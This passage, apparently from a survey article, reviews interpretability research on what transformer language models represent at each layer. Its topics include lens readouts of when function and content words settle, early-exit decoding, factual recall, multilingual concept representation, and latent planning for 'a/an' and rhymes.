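In the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies both peaked at layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. The double peak also appears in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers. As a share of the stack, the later peak is at 31 to 41 percent, close to the small model's 29 to 43 percent for relations, so the earlier peak is the new one. Bogdan speculates that large models may have two hierarchies, one for the sentence and one for the wider context. The relation could still be in the residual stream during the dip, because the two peaks were clearest in what each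 layer adds, and a layer may add little about something that is already there.

Which layer is best also depends on how a researcher extracts the vectors. Tikhomirova and Wulff probed ten models for 58 properties of words, most of them based on ratings or reaction times that psychologists had collected. Word frequency was most readable in relatively early layers, while concreteness and pleasantness were most readable later, and the models broadly agreed on this order. But when the vectors came from words in real sentences, the probes kept 80 to 90 percent of their best performance across much of the stack of layers. Vectors from words on their own gave sharper and later peaks.

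The last layer was not the best for any property in any model. *Layer by Layer*, a study of how useful each layer's vectors are for other tasks, also found that the middle layers have richer representations than the usual reliance on final layers would suggest. This makes sense because the last layers of a model that writes text have to turn a representation of the text so far into scores for possible next words.

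### What function words take from their context

In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vectors of function words carry only grammar or also reveal the subject of a text. They used 928 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, each belonging to one of 15 specialties, such as oncology or cardiology. At every layer of two encoders, ModernBERT and bigbird-roberta-large, they averaged the vectors of each abstract's content words and trained a classifier to predict the specialty from that average. They then did the same with the abstract's function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions).

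Content words identified the specialty well from the earliest layers, as expected in text full of technical nouns. Function words did much worse at first. Both groups improved around layer 19, but function words improved much more steeply and ended up identifying the specialty almost as well as content words.

The word "the" has no medical meaning of its own, so this information must have come from the context. In "the arrhythmia", attention can copy information from the noun into the vector at "the". Vallisa and colleagues found a sign of this in ModernBERT, where determiners caught up at the same layers where their vectors moved away from the neighbors they had at the input. No one intervened on the vectors to show that one change causes the other. The averaging also helps the function words, because many faint traces of a topic can add up to a clear one. A single "the" is probably still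 a much weaker clue than "arrhythmia".

Vallisa and colleagues left decoders out of this test because a decoder's vector at "the" cannot contain information from a later noun. But it can contain information from everything before it, and by the last layer it has to encode the next word. In "The cardiologist treated the", the final vector at the second "the" should reflect patients and heart conditions more than articles. A late-layer vector at a function word is therefore a poor sample of "pure grammar" in either kind of model.

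A word's grammatical class can still be partly detected from how its vector changes across the layers. For each layer, the same researchers estimated how many independent directions a word's vector and its neighbors vary in, and how much its set of neighbors had changed. A classifier given only these numbers, pooled from two encoders and two decoders, correctly separated function words from content words 88 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when the numbers were shuffled. Function words tended to spread into more directions earlier and to contract sooner, but the pattern wasn't uniform. In Llama-3.2-3B, determiners and pronouns still had a peak in the number of directions at layer 19.

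### What survives of "syntax early, meaning late"

Most of the evidence fits a loose ordering, in which properties that depend on more of the surrounding text become easy to read at deeper layers. A word's usual part of speech and basic meaning come with the word itself, so both are readable early. Relations, analogies and the sense of a whole sentence depend on several words and become readable later, often in the middle layers. There is little support for a strict pipeline, in which a model processes grammar fully before meaning.

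This would also explain some of the order in BERT. Part of speech depends mostly on the word and its neighbors, while what "she" refers to may depend on a name several sentences back. It would explain why the perfect tense was slow to emerge in Llama, too. The perfect tense is a matter of grammar, but the model needs both words of "has eaten" to recognize it.

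## Why function words tend to settle early

The amount of context a word depends on may also affect how early a model predicts it. After "the capital", a model can predict "of" from those two words alone. To predict "Canberra", it needs the name of a country and a fact about it. Lens readings tend to show function words settling before content words. The fullest evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who offer a simpler explanation: function words are common, and a common word is the best guess when a model has little information.

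### Early guesses are mostly common tokens

Gupta and colleagues truncated English Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and gave the first parts to four models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. At each layer, they recorded which token the tuned lens ranked first. They also sorted tokens by how often each occurs in Wikipedia, where the ten most common make up about a quarter of the text.

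In Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten tokens ranked first at layer 1 more than 75 percent of the time, but the ten made up only 33 percent of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common rose from about 10 percent of early predictions to about 40 percent of final ones.

Most early guesses did not last. When the top guess at layer 1 was one of the ten most common tokens, the model ended up predicting something else about 80 percent of the time. When the top guess was outside the hundred most common, the model nearly always replaced it.

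Together, these figures show that lucky first guesses account for less than half of the model's final predictions of the ten most common tokens. Out of 100 positions, one of these tokens leads at layer 1 in about 75. The model keeps about 15 of these guesses and changes the other 60. Its final predictions include 33 common tokens, so about 15 of the 33, or 45 percent, were in place at layer 1. The other 18 arrived later, replacing either a rarer token or the wrong common one, as when "of" replaces "the".

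The first guesses also carry some information about the final prediction. A model that guessed "the" everywhere at layer 1 would keep the guess only as often as it finally predicted "the". That word makes up 4 to 5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, and perhaps somewhat more of a model's top predictions, which lean toward common tokens. Keeping 20 percent of the guesses is well above that. The first layer probably uses the previous token, since "the" is a much better guess after "of" than after "a".

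Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to the limited information available in the early layers. At that point, attention has had few chances to bring in context, and the vector has not yet reached the middle layers, where earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge.

### Whether the lens creates the pattern

A lens that favored common tokens would produce the same pattern. The tuned lens gives common tokens about the right average probability, which is some evidence against this bias. But that can seem inconsistent with how often common tokens are the top prediction, which falls from 75 percent of the time at layer 1 to 33 percent at the end.

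A token can rank first with a very low probability. Suppose a lens gives "the" a probability of 5 percent at every position and divides the rest among thousands of other tokens. If "the" makes up 5 percent of the text, its average probability matches its frequency, yet it ranks first every time. A common token at the top of an early readout may therefore mean only that no other token has become more likely yet.

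The check rules out a lens that inflates common tokens, but it cannot show that the model itself has computed a prediction. Belrose and colleagues train the lens to reproduce the model's output, so a well-trained lens should get the averages about right even at a layer whose vectors contain nothing useful.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that training fits the lens to each layer separately, using the same formula. They argue that if the formula favored common tokens, those tokens should dominate at every layer, yet they dominate only at the early ones. The argument has some force, but later vectors contain more information about the next word, which leaves less room for a bias to show.

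The logit lens gives the opposite result, mostly ranking rare tokens first in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's known failure to decode early vectors. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the thousand most common, so a readout close to noise will usually rank one of them first. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves the finding about early guesses dependent on the tuned lens.

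They also used the released lenses, which the 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper calls severely undertrained. An undertrained lens might miss signs of a specific noun and keep predicting "the" for more layers than a better lens would. Content words would then appear to settle later than they do, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

### What it means to lead at layer 5

Gupta and colleagues gave each model 100,000 of these openings and used a language-processing program to label the part of speech of each predicted word. They found the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked that word first. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers, determiners reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it much later, close to layer 20.

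This measure, the first crossing, counts an early lead even when the model later drops it, so it favors words that models predict by default, such as "the". "Canberra" almost never gets an early lead this way, because no model predicts it by default.

An average of 5 could therefore describe two very different situations. If 45 percent of determiners led at layer 1, the share calculated above for the ten common tokens, the rest would first lead at about layer 8 on average:

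(5 − 0.45 × 1) / 0.55 ≈ 8.3

They would still be far ahead of the nouns. But if 80 percent of determiners led at layer 1, the rest would average layer 21:

(5 − 0.80 × 1) / 0.20 = 21

In that case, determiners that the model did not guess by default would settle no earlier than content words. The average alone does not show which situation is closer to the truth.

The last crossing is the layer from which a token stays in first place. Using it partly avoids this problem, because it ignores temporary leads. Gupta and colleagues report that function words still settle before content words by this measure, so chance early leads don't fully explain the pattern.

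The last crossing still counts a default guess as settled early if no other token ever overtakes it. Suppose "the" ranks first at every layer, with a probability of 5 percent at layer 1 and 90 percent from layer 15 onward. Both crossings are at layer 1, although there is little support for "the" until layer 15. Measures based on rank cannot show whether later layers strengthened a guess or just left it in first place.

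Early exit has a similar weakness. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation as when it was a content word. This measures what share of the final function words were already in place, not how reliable the early guesses were. For the ten common tokens at layer 1, 45 percent of the final predictions were already in place, while 20 percent of the early guesses matched the final prediction.

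Function words matched almost twice as often as content words at layer 10, but the two classes still overlap considerably. Some nouns and verbs must settle in the first third of the stack, and some function words must settle later.

### Comparing equally predictable words

Function words tend to be both common and easy to predict, so testing whether word class itself matters requires comparing them with equally predictable content words. Riccio and Maturo made a similar comparison.

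They sorted words into ten bands by their final surprisal. Within each band, they compared the 20% of words with the highest resolution depth, D, to the 20% with the lowest. D is the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes, so a high value means the change came late. They repeated the comparison for 80 pairs, each combining one of ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with a collection of English texts.

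Function words made up a slightly larger share of the late words than of the early ones, with medians of 55 and 50 percent, and the late group had the larger share in 60 of the 80 combinations. If function words settled early because of their class, the late group should have had the smaller share. Late words were also more frequent in 65 combinations and shorter in 74, typically by about half a letter.

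This does not contradict Gupta and colleagues, who did not hold predictability constant in their comparison. In 79 of the 80 combinations, words with higher surprisal tended to have a higher D, although the correlation was never above 0.44. Function words usually have low surprisal, so they can settle earlier on average even if they settle no earlier than equally predictable content words.

The small reversal is harder to interpret because the comparison matched words by their final surprisal, not their starting surprisal. Suppose "the" starts with a probability of 5 percent (a surprisal of 3) and an uncommon noun starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 (a surprisal of 11.5). At a depth of 0.2, the noun's surprisal falls to 3. At a depth of 0.8, the surprisal of both words falls from 3 to 2.

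D for "the" = 0.8

D for the noun = (0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 1) / 9.5 ≈ 0.26

The late step is the same for both words. D is much lower for the noun only because the noun had further to rise in the early layers, while "the" was already a reasonable guess. An effect like this could produce the five-point difference. It could also hide a real early advantage for function words, so the matched comparison does not rule out such an advantage.

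Comparing occurrences of the same word largely avoids this difficulty, because the word is equally common in both groups. Riccio and Maturo list the most frequent early and late words of middling surprisal in one case, GPT-2 XL processing *Guardian* articles. The late list is "and", "in", "a", "the", "to", "for", "more" and "of". The early list is "the", "have", "has", "is" and "was", so "the" appears on both lists.

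The word "the" can settle early in one sentence and late in another, so its word class and overall frequency can't explain the difference. Riccio and Maturo suggest that a word settles late when the nearby words leave the choice open and the wider context decides it. Many of the late words begin a phrase. After "The minister resigned", the sentence could go on with "and", "in", "to" or a period, and "resigned" does little to narrow the choice. The words "one of", by contrast, already make "the" likely to come next.

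### Function words depend on nearby words

Older research supports the idea that function words usually need only nearby context. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a type of network widely used before transformers that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained it normally, then hid all but the most recent words during testing. If hiding the distant words made a prediction worse, the model had been using them.

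Only the last 10 tokens mattered for predicting determiners, but predictions of nouns and verbs got worse when the model lost more distant context. In the same experiment, the model needed only the last 50 tokens to predict words that appeared at least 800 times in the training text, and more than 200 for rarer words.

Word order also mattered mainly at short range. Shuffling the words within a stretch of 20 tokens made predictions considerably worse when the stretch was right next to the predicted word, but had very little effect when it was further back. The LSTM seemed to use only the general topic of distant text. This fits the difference between function words and content words, since knowing the topic helps to predict a noun but is little help in predicting whether the next word is "of" or "in".

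These results concern distance in the text, not depth in a transformer. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, 2025) suggests a link between the two by proposing four stages of processing. In the first, the early layers combine each token with its local context. Later stages build features relevant to the task, turn them into candidate predictions and then adjust the final probabilities. If a model processes nearby context first, it can predict words that depend on that context before it has gathered the information it needs to predict other words.

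Lens readings fit this account. According to Riccio and Maturo, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) found that surprisal read from early layers resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Surprisal from later layers is closer to that of a model using the full context.

The account also predicts that a content word should settle early when its neighbors determine it. A likely example is "Emirates" after "the United Arab". Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in names that span several tokens, where the later tokens ranked first at shallower layers than the first token did. Word class cannot explain this difference, because all the tokens in such a name belong to a content word.

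Frequency explains much of what a lens shows at the first layers, and nearby context is the best explanation for later differences. Word class is a convenient label for words that tend to be both frequent and predictable from nearby context. None of these experiments varied class, frequency and the distance of the useful context separately, so class itself may still have a small effect.

### Replication in a newer model

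*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, compared parts of speech in GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers. It used 2,500 text samples and analyzed the code samples separately. It applied the logit lens at each layer to track the rank of the word that actually came next. It counted a word as settled at the first layer from which its rank stayed unchanged for five layers in a row. If a word never met this condition, the project recorded the last layer.

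| Part of speech | Average settling layer in Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|
| Conjunction | 22 |
| Determiner | 25 |
| Preposition | 25 |
| Auxiliary verb | 27 |
| Noun | 27 |
| Verb | 27 |
| Proper noun | 28 |

The order in which word classes settle matches that of Gupta and colleagues, except for auxiliary verbs. The order was broadly similar in news, scientific writing, children's stories and social media posts, and GPT-2 had a similar overall profile. But determiners settle only about two layers before nouns here, compared with about 15 in the larger models. Auxiliary verbs settle no earlier than nouns, so the order does not divide cleanly into function words and content words.

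The order may also reflect accuracy more than timing. For 81.4 percent of verbs, the right word did not rank first at any layer, compared with 32.6 percent of determiners. A word ranked in the thousands changes rank slightly at almost every layer, so it rarely holds one rank for five layers and usually receives the value 28 by default.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every word that never ranked first received a 28. For determiners to average 25, the remaining 67.4 percent must have settled at about layer 23.5:

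(25 − 0.326 × 28) / 0.674 ≈ 23.5

If the verbs that did rank first at some layer also settled at 23.5, the average for all verbs would be:

0.814 × 28 + 0.186 × 23.5 ≈ 27.2

The project reports 27. The whole gap between determiners and verbs could therefore arise because the model guesses more determiners correctly, even if correct determiners and correct verbs settle at the same depth. The calculation uses rounded averages, and some words that never ranked first may have held a steady rank by chance, but it still shows that the settling layers alone are not good evidence of a difference in timing.

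Rathi also excluded words that settled before layer 10, because the logit lens is unreliable there. Gupta and colleagues found that determiners first become the top prediction in those excluded layers. Rathi's project therefore supports the order in a newer model, but it could not have detected determiners becoming the top prediction that early.

Predictions of function words can still change after the average layer at which they settle. In an early exit test, Rathi stopped the computation at that layer for each word category, and the predictions matched those of the full model 84.6 percent of the time for conjunctions and 84 percent for determiners.

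### Early exit in recent models

Engineers are interested in early settling because it could make models cheaper to run. If a model has already decided on "of" halfway up, it could skip the remaining layers for that token. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested whether this still works in recent models. They gave each layer a score that balances the computation saved against similarity to the final output:

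score at layer k = S^α × [(L − k) / L]^(1 − α)

Here L is the number of layers, and (L − k) / L is the share of layers that stopping at layer k would skip. S measures how closely the token scores at layer k resemble the final ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance between S and the share of layers skipped. A model's overall score is the average over all layers before the last.

Wei and colleagues also estimated the most computation a model could save by skipping layers. They compared every layer with the final output and used the first layer that was similar enough. A real system could not do this without running the whole model. They set the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy within about five percentage points.

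| Model | Overall score | Layers skipped on a general knowledge test | Layers skipped on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models offer fewer opportunities for early exit. Their results support this for the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. But Qwen's scores rose from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51 over three generations, and the highest score in the table belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025.

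Training seems to make models settle on their output in later layers. In early checkpoints of Pythia-12B, similarity to the final output rose steadily from layer to layer. By the end of training, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose near the top. Similarity also rose later in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B than in the base version. Larger models generally scored higher, perhaps because they have more layers to spare.

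These results do not directly show that function words now settle later, because Wei and colleagues did not separate tokens by part of speech. They can be compared with the tuned lens results for one model, Llama3-8B. With the tuned lens, determiners first become the model's top prediction at about layer 5 of 32 on average, but early exit skipped only 0.18 percent of its layers on the knowledge test, or about one layer for every 17 tokens.

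The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A function word such as a determiner may rank first at an early layer even with a low probability, while the exit test requires the whole list of token scores to resemble the final one. The exit test also applies the model's own unembedding to middle layers, as the logit lens does, so it can miss a prediction that is present in another form.

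Other evidence suggests that the later layers of recent models do less than these low savings imply. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, layers in the second half contributed much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and skipping them had a much smaller effect. The later layers may mostly adjust predictions that earlier layers have already formed, but those adjustments could still be large enough to make an early readout fail.

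Gupta and colleagues treat the early settling of function words as an example of a broader principle, that models use fewer layers for easier predictions. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues tested this principle in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, using questions about family stories that were harder when the model had to combine more relationships. They found only limited evidence for it in pretrained models, though some larger models needed fewer layers to reach a plausible answer on easier questions. A word that depends on its neighbors can settle early simply because local information becomes available first, even if the model does not adjust its use of layers to difficulty.

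## When facts, choices and plans take shape

On average, function words reach the top of a lens readout before content words, but producing content words involves several kinds of computation. To write "Canberra", a model has to recall a fact. To answer a multiple-choice question, it has to pick one of a few permitted letters. To write "an accountant" correctly, it needs some information about the noun before it writes the article, so the function word depends on the content word.

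### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, based their four stages of processing on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the first stage, which they call detokenization, attention in the early layers concentrates on the last few tokens and joins the fragments of a word or name into one unit. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to trace this process to layer 1 for English words in Llama2-7B. In that layer, attention passes a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last fragment's own vector.

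The second stage is feature engineering. Through the early and middle layers, probes get much better at recovering information such as place and time, while logit lens readouts make little progress toward the final prediction. A third stage begins about halfway through the layers, when "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, become common. They are most frequent about 85 percent of the way through. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues treat this as a fourth stage, which adjusts the final probabilities.

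Predictions seem to come from many neurons at once. In one test, a probe reading a group of neurons predicted whether the next token was "-ing" better than a probe reading any single neuron in the group.

The stages are a rough guide. Lad and colleagues warn that they overlap and that some kinds of token may be processed differently, which would not show up in averages over a million tokens. The apparent lack of progress in the second stage may also partly reflect the limits of the logit lens.

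### Recalling a fact

Factual recall seems to belong mainly to the second stage. Lad and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both cite earlier research that places it in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers. The output of such a network is a sum over its neurons:

feed-forward(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) vᵢ, over all neurons i

Here aᵢ(x) is how strongly neuron i responds to the vector x, and vᵢ is a fixed vector, learned in training, that the neuron adds to the residual stream. This lets the network act like a lookup table. For example, if some neurons respond to a vector that encodes both "Australia" and a request for a capital, and their fixed vectors point toward "Canberra", the network adds the answer. In practice, neurons in several layers may each supply part of a fact.

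The lookup can also happen before the last word of the prompt. The middle layers at "Australia" can add facts about the country, and attention can then carry the relevant one to "is".

Gupta and colleagues measured when recalled answers emerge, using prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". They kept only the answers that the model got right and grouped them by length. With the tuned lens, one-token answers first reached rank 1 at about layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama3-8B. For three-token answers in Pythia, the layer depended on the position of the token:

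| Token of the answer | Layer at which it first ranks first, on average |
|---|---|
| First | 27 |
| Second | 20 |
| Third | 12 |

All three tokens of "New York City" are part of the answer, but "City" is likely to follow "New York" even without the question. Recall is therefore hardest at the first token. Later tokens tended to need fewer layers even when the recalled answer was wrong.

The three averages come from different sets of prompts (409 for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third), probably because a model often gets a later token right once it has the earlier ones, even where it would have missed the first. If so, the extra prompts are harder and should make the later tokens look slower, so they probably did not create the gap.

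It is less clear why, in Pythia, a one-token answer emerges about ten layers before the first token of a longer one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that longer answers emerge later because the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. A simpler explanation is that one-token answers are probably more familiar facts as well as more common words, since tokenizers tend to give common names their own token and split rare ones.

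### Gathering the options, then choosing

In a multiple-choice test, the form of the answer is a letter from A to D, and the content is which letter. Gupta and colleagues gave models four solved examples and a new question, then tracked the ranks of the permitted answers through the layers. In Pythia-6.9B, all the permitted answers rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the model. After that, the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task with the labels "positive" and "negative", "positive" led on average until the last layer.

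The model may need little understanding of the question to gather the options, because the solved examples already show that every answer is a letter. Gupta and colleagues call the second phase "reasoning", but they tracked the ranks of the options and did not examine how the model compares them. The leading letter might also keep changing because the model is close to guessing.

Gupta and colleagues patched vectors from the sentiment task into multiple-choice questions. Vectors copied past the transition made the model answer with a sentiment label instead of a letter, which supports the boundary between the phases. The experiment doesn't show when the model picks a particular label, because they counted either label as a success, regardless of which one the sentiment run had favored.

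Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied the model's choice of answer in 943 cases where Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, answered a reading-comprehension question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. They patched one layer at a time, copying the vector at the last token of the prompt from the correct run into the incorrect one. Accuracy was 22 percent when they patched layer 16 and 71 percent when they patched layer 17. Vectors from a different question never gave accuracy much above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the useful vectors must have carried information specific to the question.

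Halfway through the layers, then, the last vector usually holds enough information to determine the choice. That information could be the right option's letter or its meaning. The test cannot separate the two, because both versions of a question have the same correct letter.

### A concept before its language

Translation allows a similar comparison, since the same idea can be expressed in different languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7 percent English, to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. Using the logit lens, they found neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent in the first half of the layers. Then "flower" ranked highest until the Chinese word overtook it near the end. In the 80-layer model, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70.

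Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens because it approximates the model's output. It would have tended to turn a middle-layer "flower" into the Chinese word, removing the effect they were looking for.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent a concept, and that training mostly on English has placed concepts closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They prefer this explanation of the readouts to another possibility, that Llama-2 translates into English first and then into Chinese. Their evidence is that the middle-layer vectors pointed largely in directions that have little effect on any token's score, so the vectors contained much more than the English word.

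Patching supports the idea that the concept and the language are separate. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), researchers copied vectors from a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different concept, then measured how likely the model was to produce each concept in each language. According to *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering the output language, this work showed that patching can separate the two kinds of information.

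A readout of "flower" shows the concept and the choice of English together, so it cannot show which came first. Qian and Scherrer separated the two by varying which vectors they copied from one run into another. In one set of tests, one run translated a sentence into a language such as Chinese, and the other translated the same sentence into English. Copying the last vector at layer 16 of Gemma from the English run into the other run switched most outputs to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, and so did the average vector from all the English runs. This suggests that the copied vector carried the output language at that layer, but nothing measurable about the sentence.

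In another set, both runs translated into the same language. For example, one might translate a sentence badly from Kashmiri into English, and the other might translate it well from Hindi. Copying vectors could not help by changing the output language, so any improvement had to come from the content. Vectors copied from the same sentence began to improve the translation at layer 17, while vectors from other sentences made it worse.

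A third comparison used requests for languages other than English. These mostly took effect much later:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English begins | Content begins to transfer | Closely related language begins to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The gap between English and content is only one layer, but it appears in all three models. The evidence is weakest for Llama, because its switch to English takes several layers and the right sentence already has a small advantage when the switch begins.

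Another test on Gemma supports this finding. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They removed the features peculiar to each sentence before copying the vector. This improved the results at layer 16 but worsened them from layer 17 onward. Information about the particular sentence therefore became useful at layer 17, where content began to transfer.

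Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models start with English by default, add the content, and then settle on the requested language. The patching results alone do not establish that English is the default, because the successful runs in that test had all received a request for English. The test shows that such a request takes effect early. The claim that models pass through English without being asked depends more on lens readouts like those of Wendler and colleagues.

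The evidence for the last step is even weaker. Patching turned 68 to 94 percent of outputs into English, but it turned at most 12 percent into a closely related language, such as Swedish instead of Norwegian Nynorsk. For languages with different scripts, such as Khmer and Chinese, the best rate was 44 percent. The patch also didn't change the prompt tokens that name the requested language. Later layers can still use those tokens, so the last token's vector may be the wrong place to look for the decision.

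How strongly English appears in the middle layers depends on the training data. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) found that English competed strongly with the requested language in Llama-2, but less so in Aya-23 and Apertus, whose training was more multilingual. A shared middle region can also form without English training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese had representations that were most mixed across languages in layers 5 and 6.

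A shared region can still contain language-specific information. The full title of *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) ends with the answer "Everywhere". This is compatible with a late switch, just as grammatical number can be readable at every layer long before the verb that depends on it appears in the sentence.

### Writing "an" because of "accountant"

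English uses "a" or "an" depending on the sound that follows. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used such cases to test whether models plan without writing a plan down.

They define forward planning as a model's internal representation of a future word causing the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the future word. Finding a future word in a readout, including one in the J-space, is not enough by itself to show either kind of planning.

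They give "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example that may fall short. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model can write "is" without it. Likewise, in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", writing "is" doesn't show that the model has already retrieved the city.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. All the models were good at predicting "a", the more common article, but only the larger ones could also predict "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it.

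To see how the model chose between "a" and "an", the researchers used transcoders, which replace each feed-forward network with a large set of features that ideally respond to one concept each. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. They activated other features that promote "a" or "an", which raised the score of "an".

When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero, the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied those features by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became more likely. Both changes had little effect where the right article was "a", perhaps because a model can get "a" right by default.

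The features for "accountant" might also have raised the score of "an" without any intermediate step. When Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed to check this, the effects became much weaker. Another objection is that the models might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. To answer it, they used prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb must be "is" because the answer will be 1. The larger models handled these as well. Smaller ones could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

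Features for the planned word accounted for only a small share of the total influence on the article. Steering with them often made a model write the planned word, but seldom made it write "a" or "an". Still, the zeroing and multiplying experiments are good evidence that a function word in these sentences can depend on a content word the model has not yet written.

### Planning toward a rhyme

A rhyme requires planning over a longer distance. The best-known case is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues studied at Anthropic in 2025. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model read a line ending in "grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned ending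 had also influenced the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3 and found mostly forward planning. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of couplets with a full rhyme. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, about 40 percent of the model's second lines ended with the new rhyme.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original lines and those written under steering, then had the steered model supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so steering had done little to make it choose earlier words that led to that rhyme. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, which they seemed to use to plan short phrases such as "in the night".

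Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and found backward planning in all of them. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity in new runs. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

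They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, and had the model complete what remained without steering. The new word often belonged to the intended rhyme family, more often than chance would predict. They take this as evidence that the model had built the line around the rhyme.

That inference is not fully secure. A model without any backward plan would still choose a final word that rhymes and fits the line, so the line would make that word more likely when the model had to supply it again. Hanna and Ameisen's test may instead hide the line's contribution. Their steering stays on while the model supplies the last word, so it may produce the rhyme whether or not the rest of the line makes that word more likely.

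Evidence from the middle of the line avoids both problems. In four couplets from Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues examined points where steering changed the next words, for example from "every trick" to "sun and rain". At these points, two attention heads read from the end of the first line. Copying only their activity from the steered run into the normal run reproduced 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on the next token. This shows that the rhyme influenced words before the last one, at least in this model and these couplets.

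Maar and colleagues also found that steering toward a different noun changed the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. This need not conflict with small Qwen-3 models failing to predict "an", because a weak plan can make "an" more likely without making it the top choice.

### Connectives that change the direction of reasoning

In reasoning that a model writes out, some small words come before the content they affect. A model that has written "the total is 12" might continue with "so", "wait" or "however", and the rest of the solution may depend on which. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for such points by measuring the entropy of each prediction:

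H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), over all tokens w

They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed H for more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain of the next token. A fifth were above 0.672, which is just under the entropy of a fair coin flip (0.693 with natural logarithms). Tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "wait", "because" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and parts of code or formulas.

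Traditional word classes do not fit this pattern well. "Because" counts as a function word and "however", being an adverb, as a content word, although both link one statement to another.

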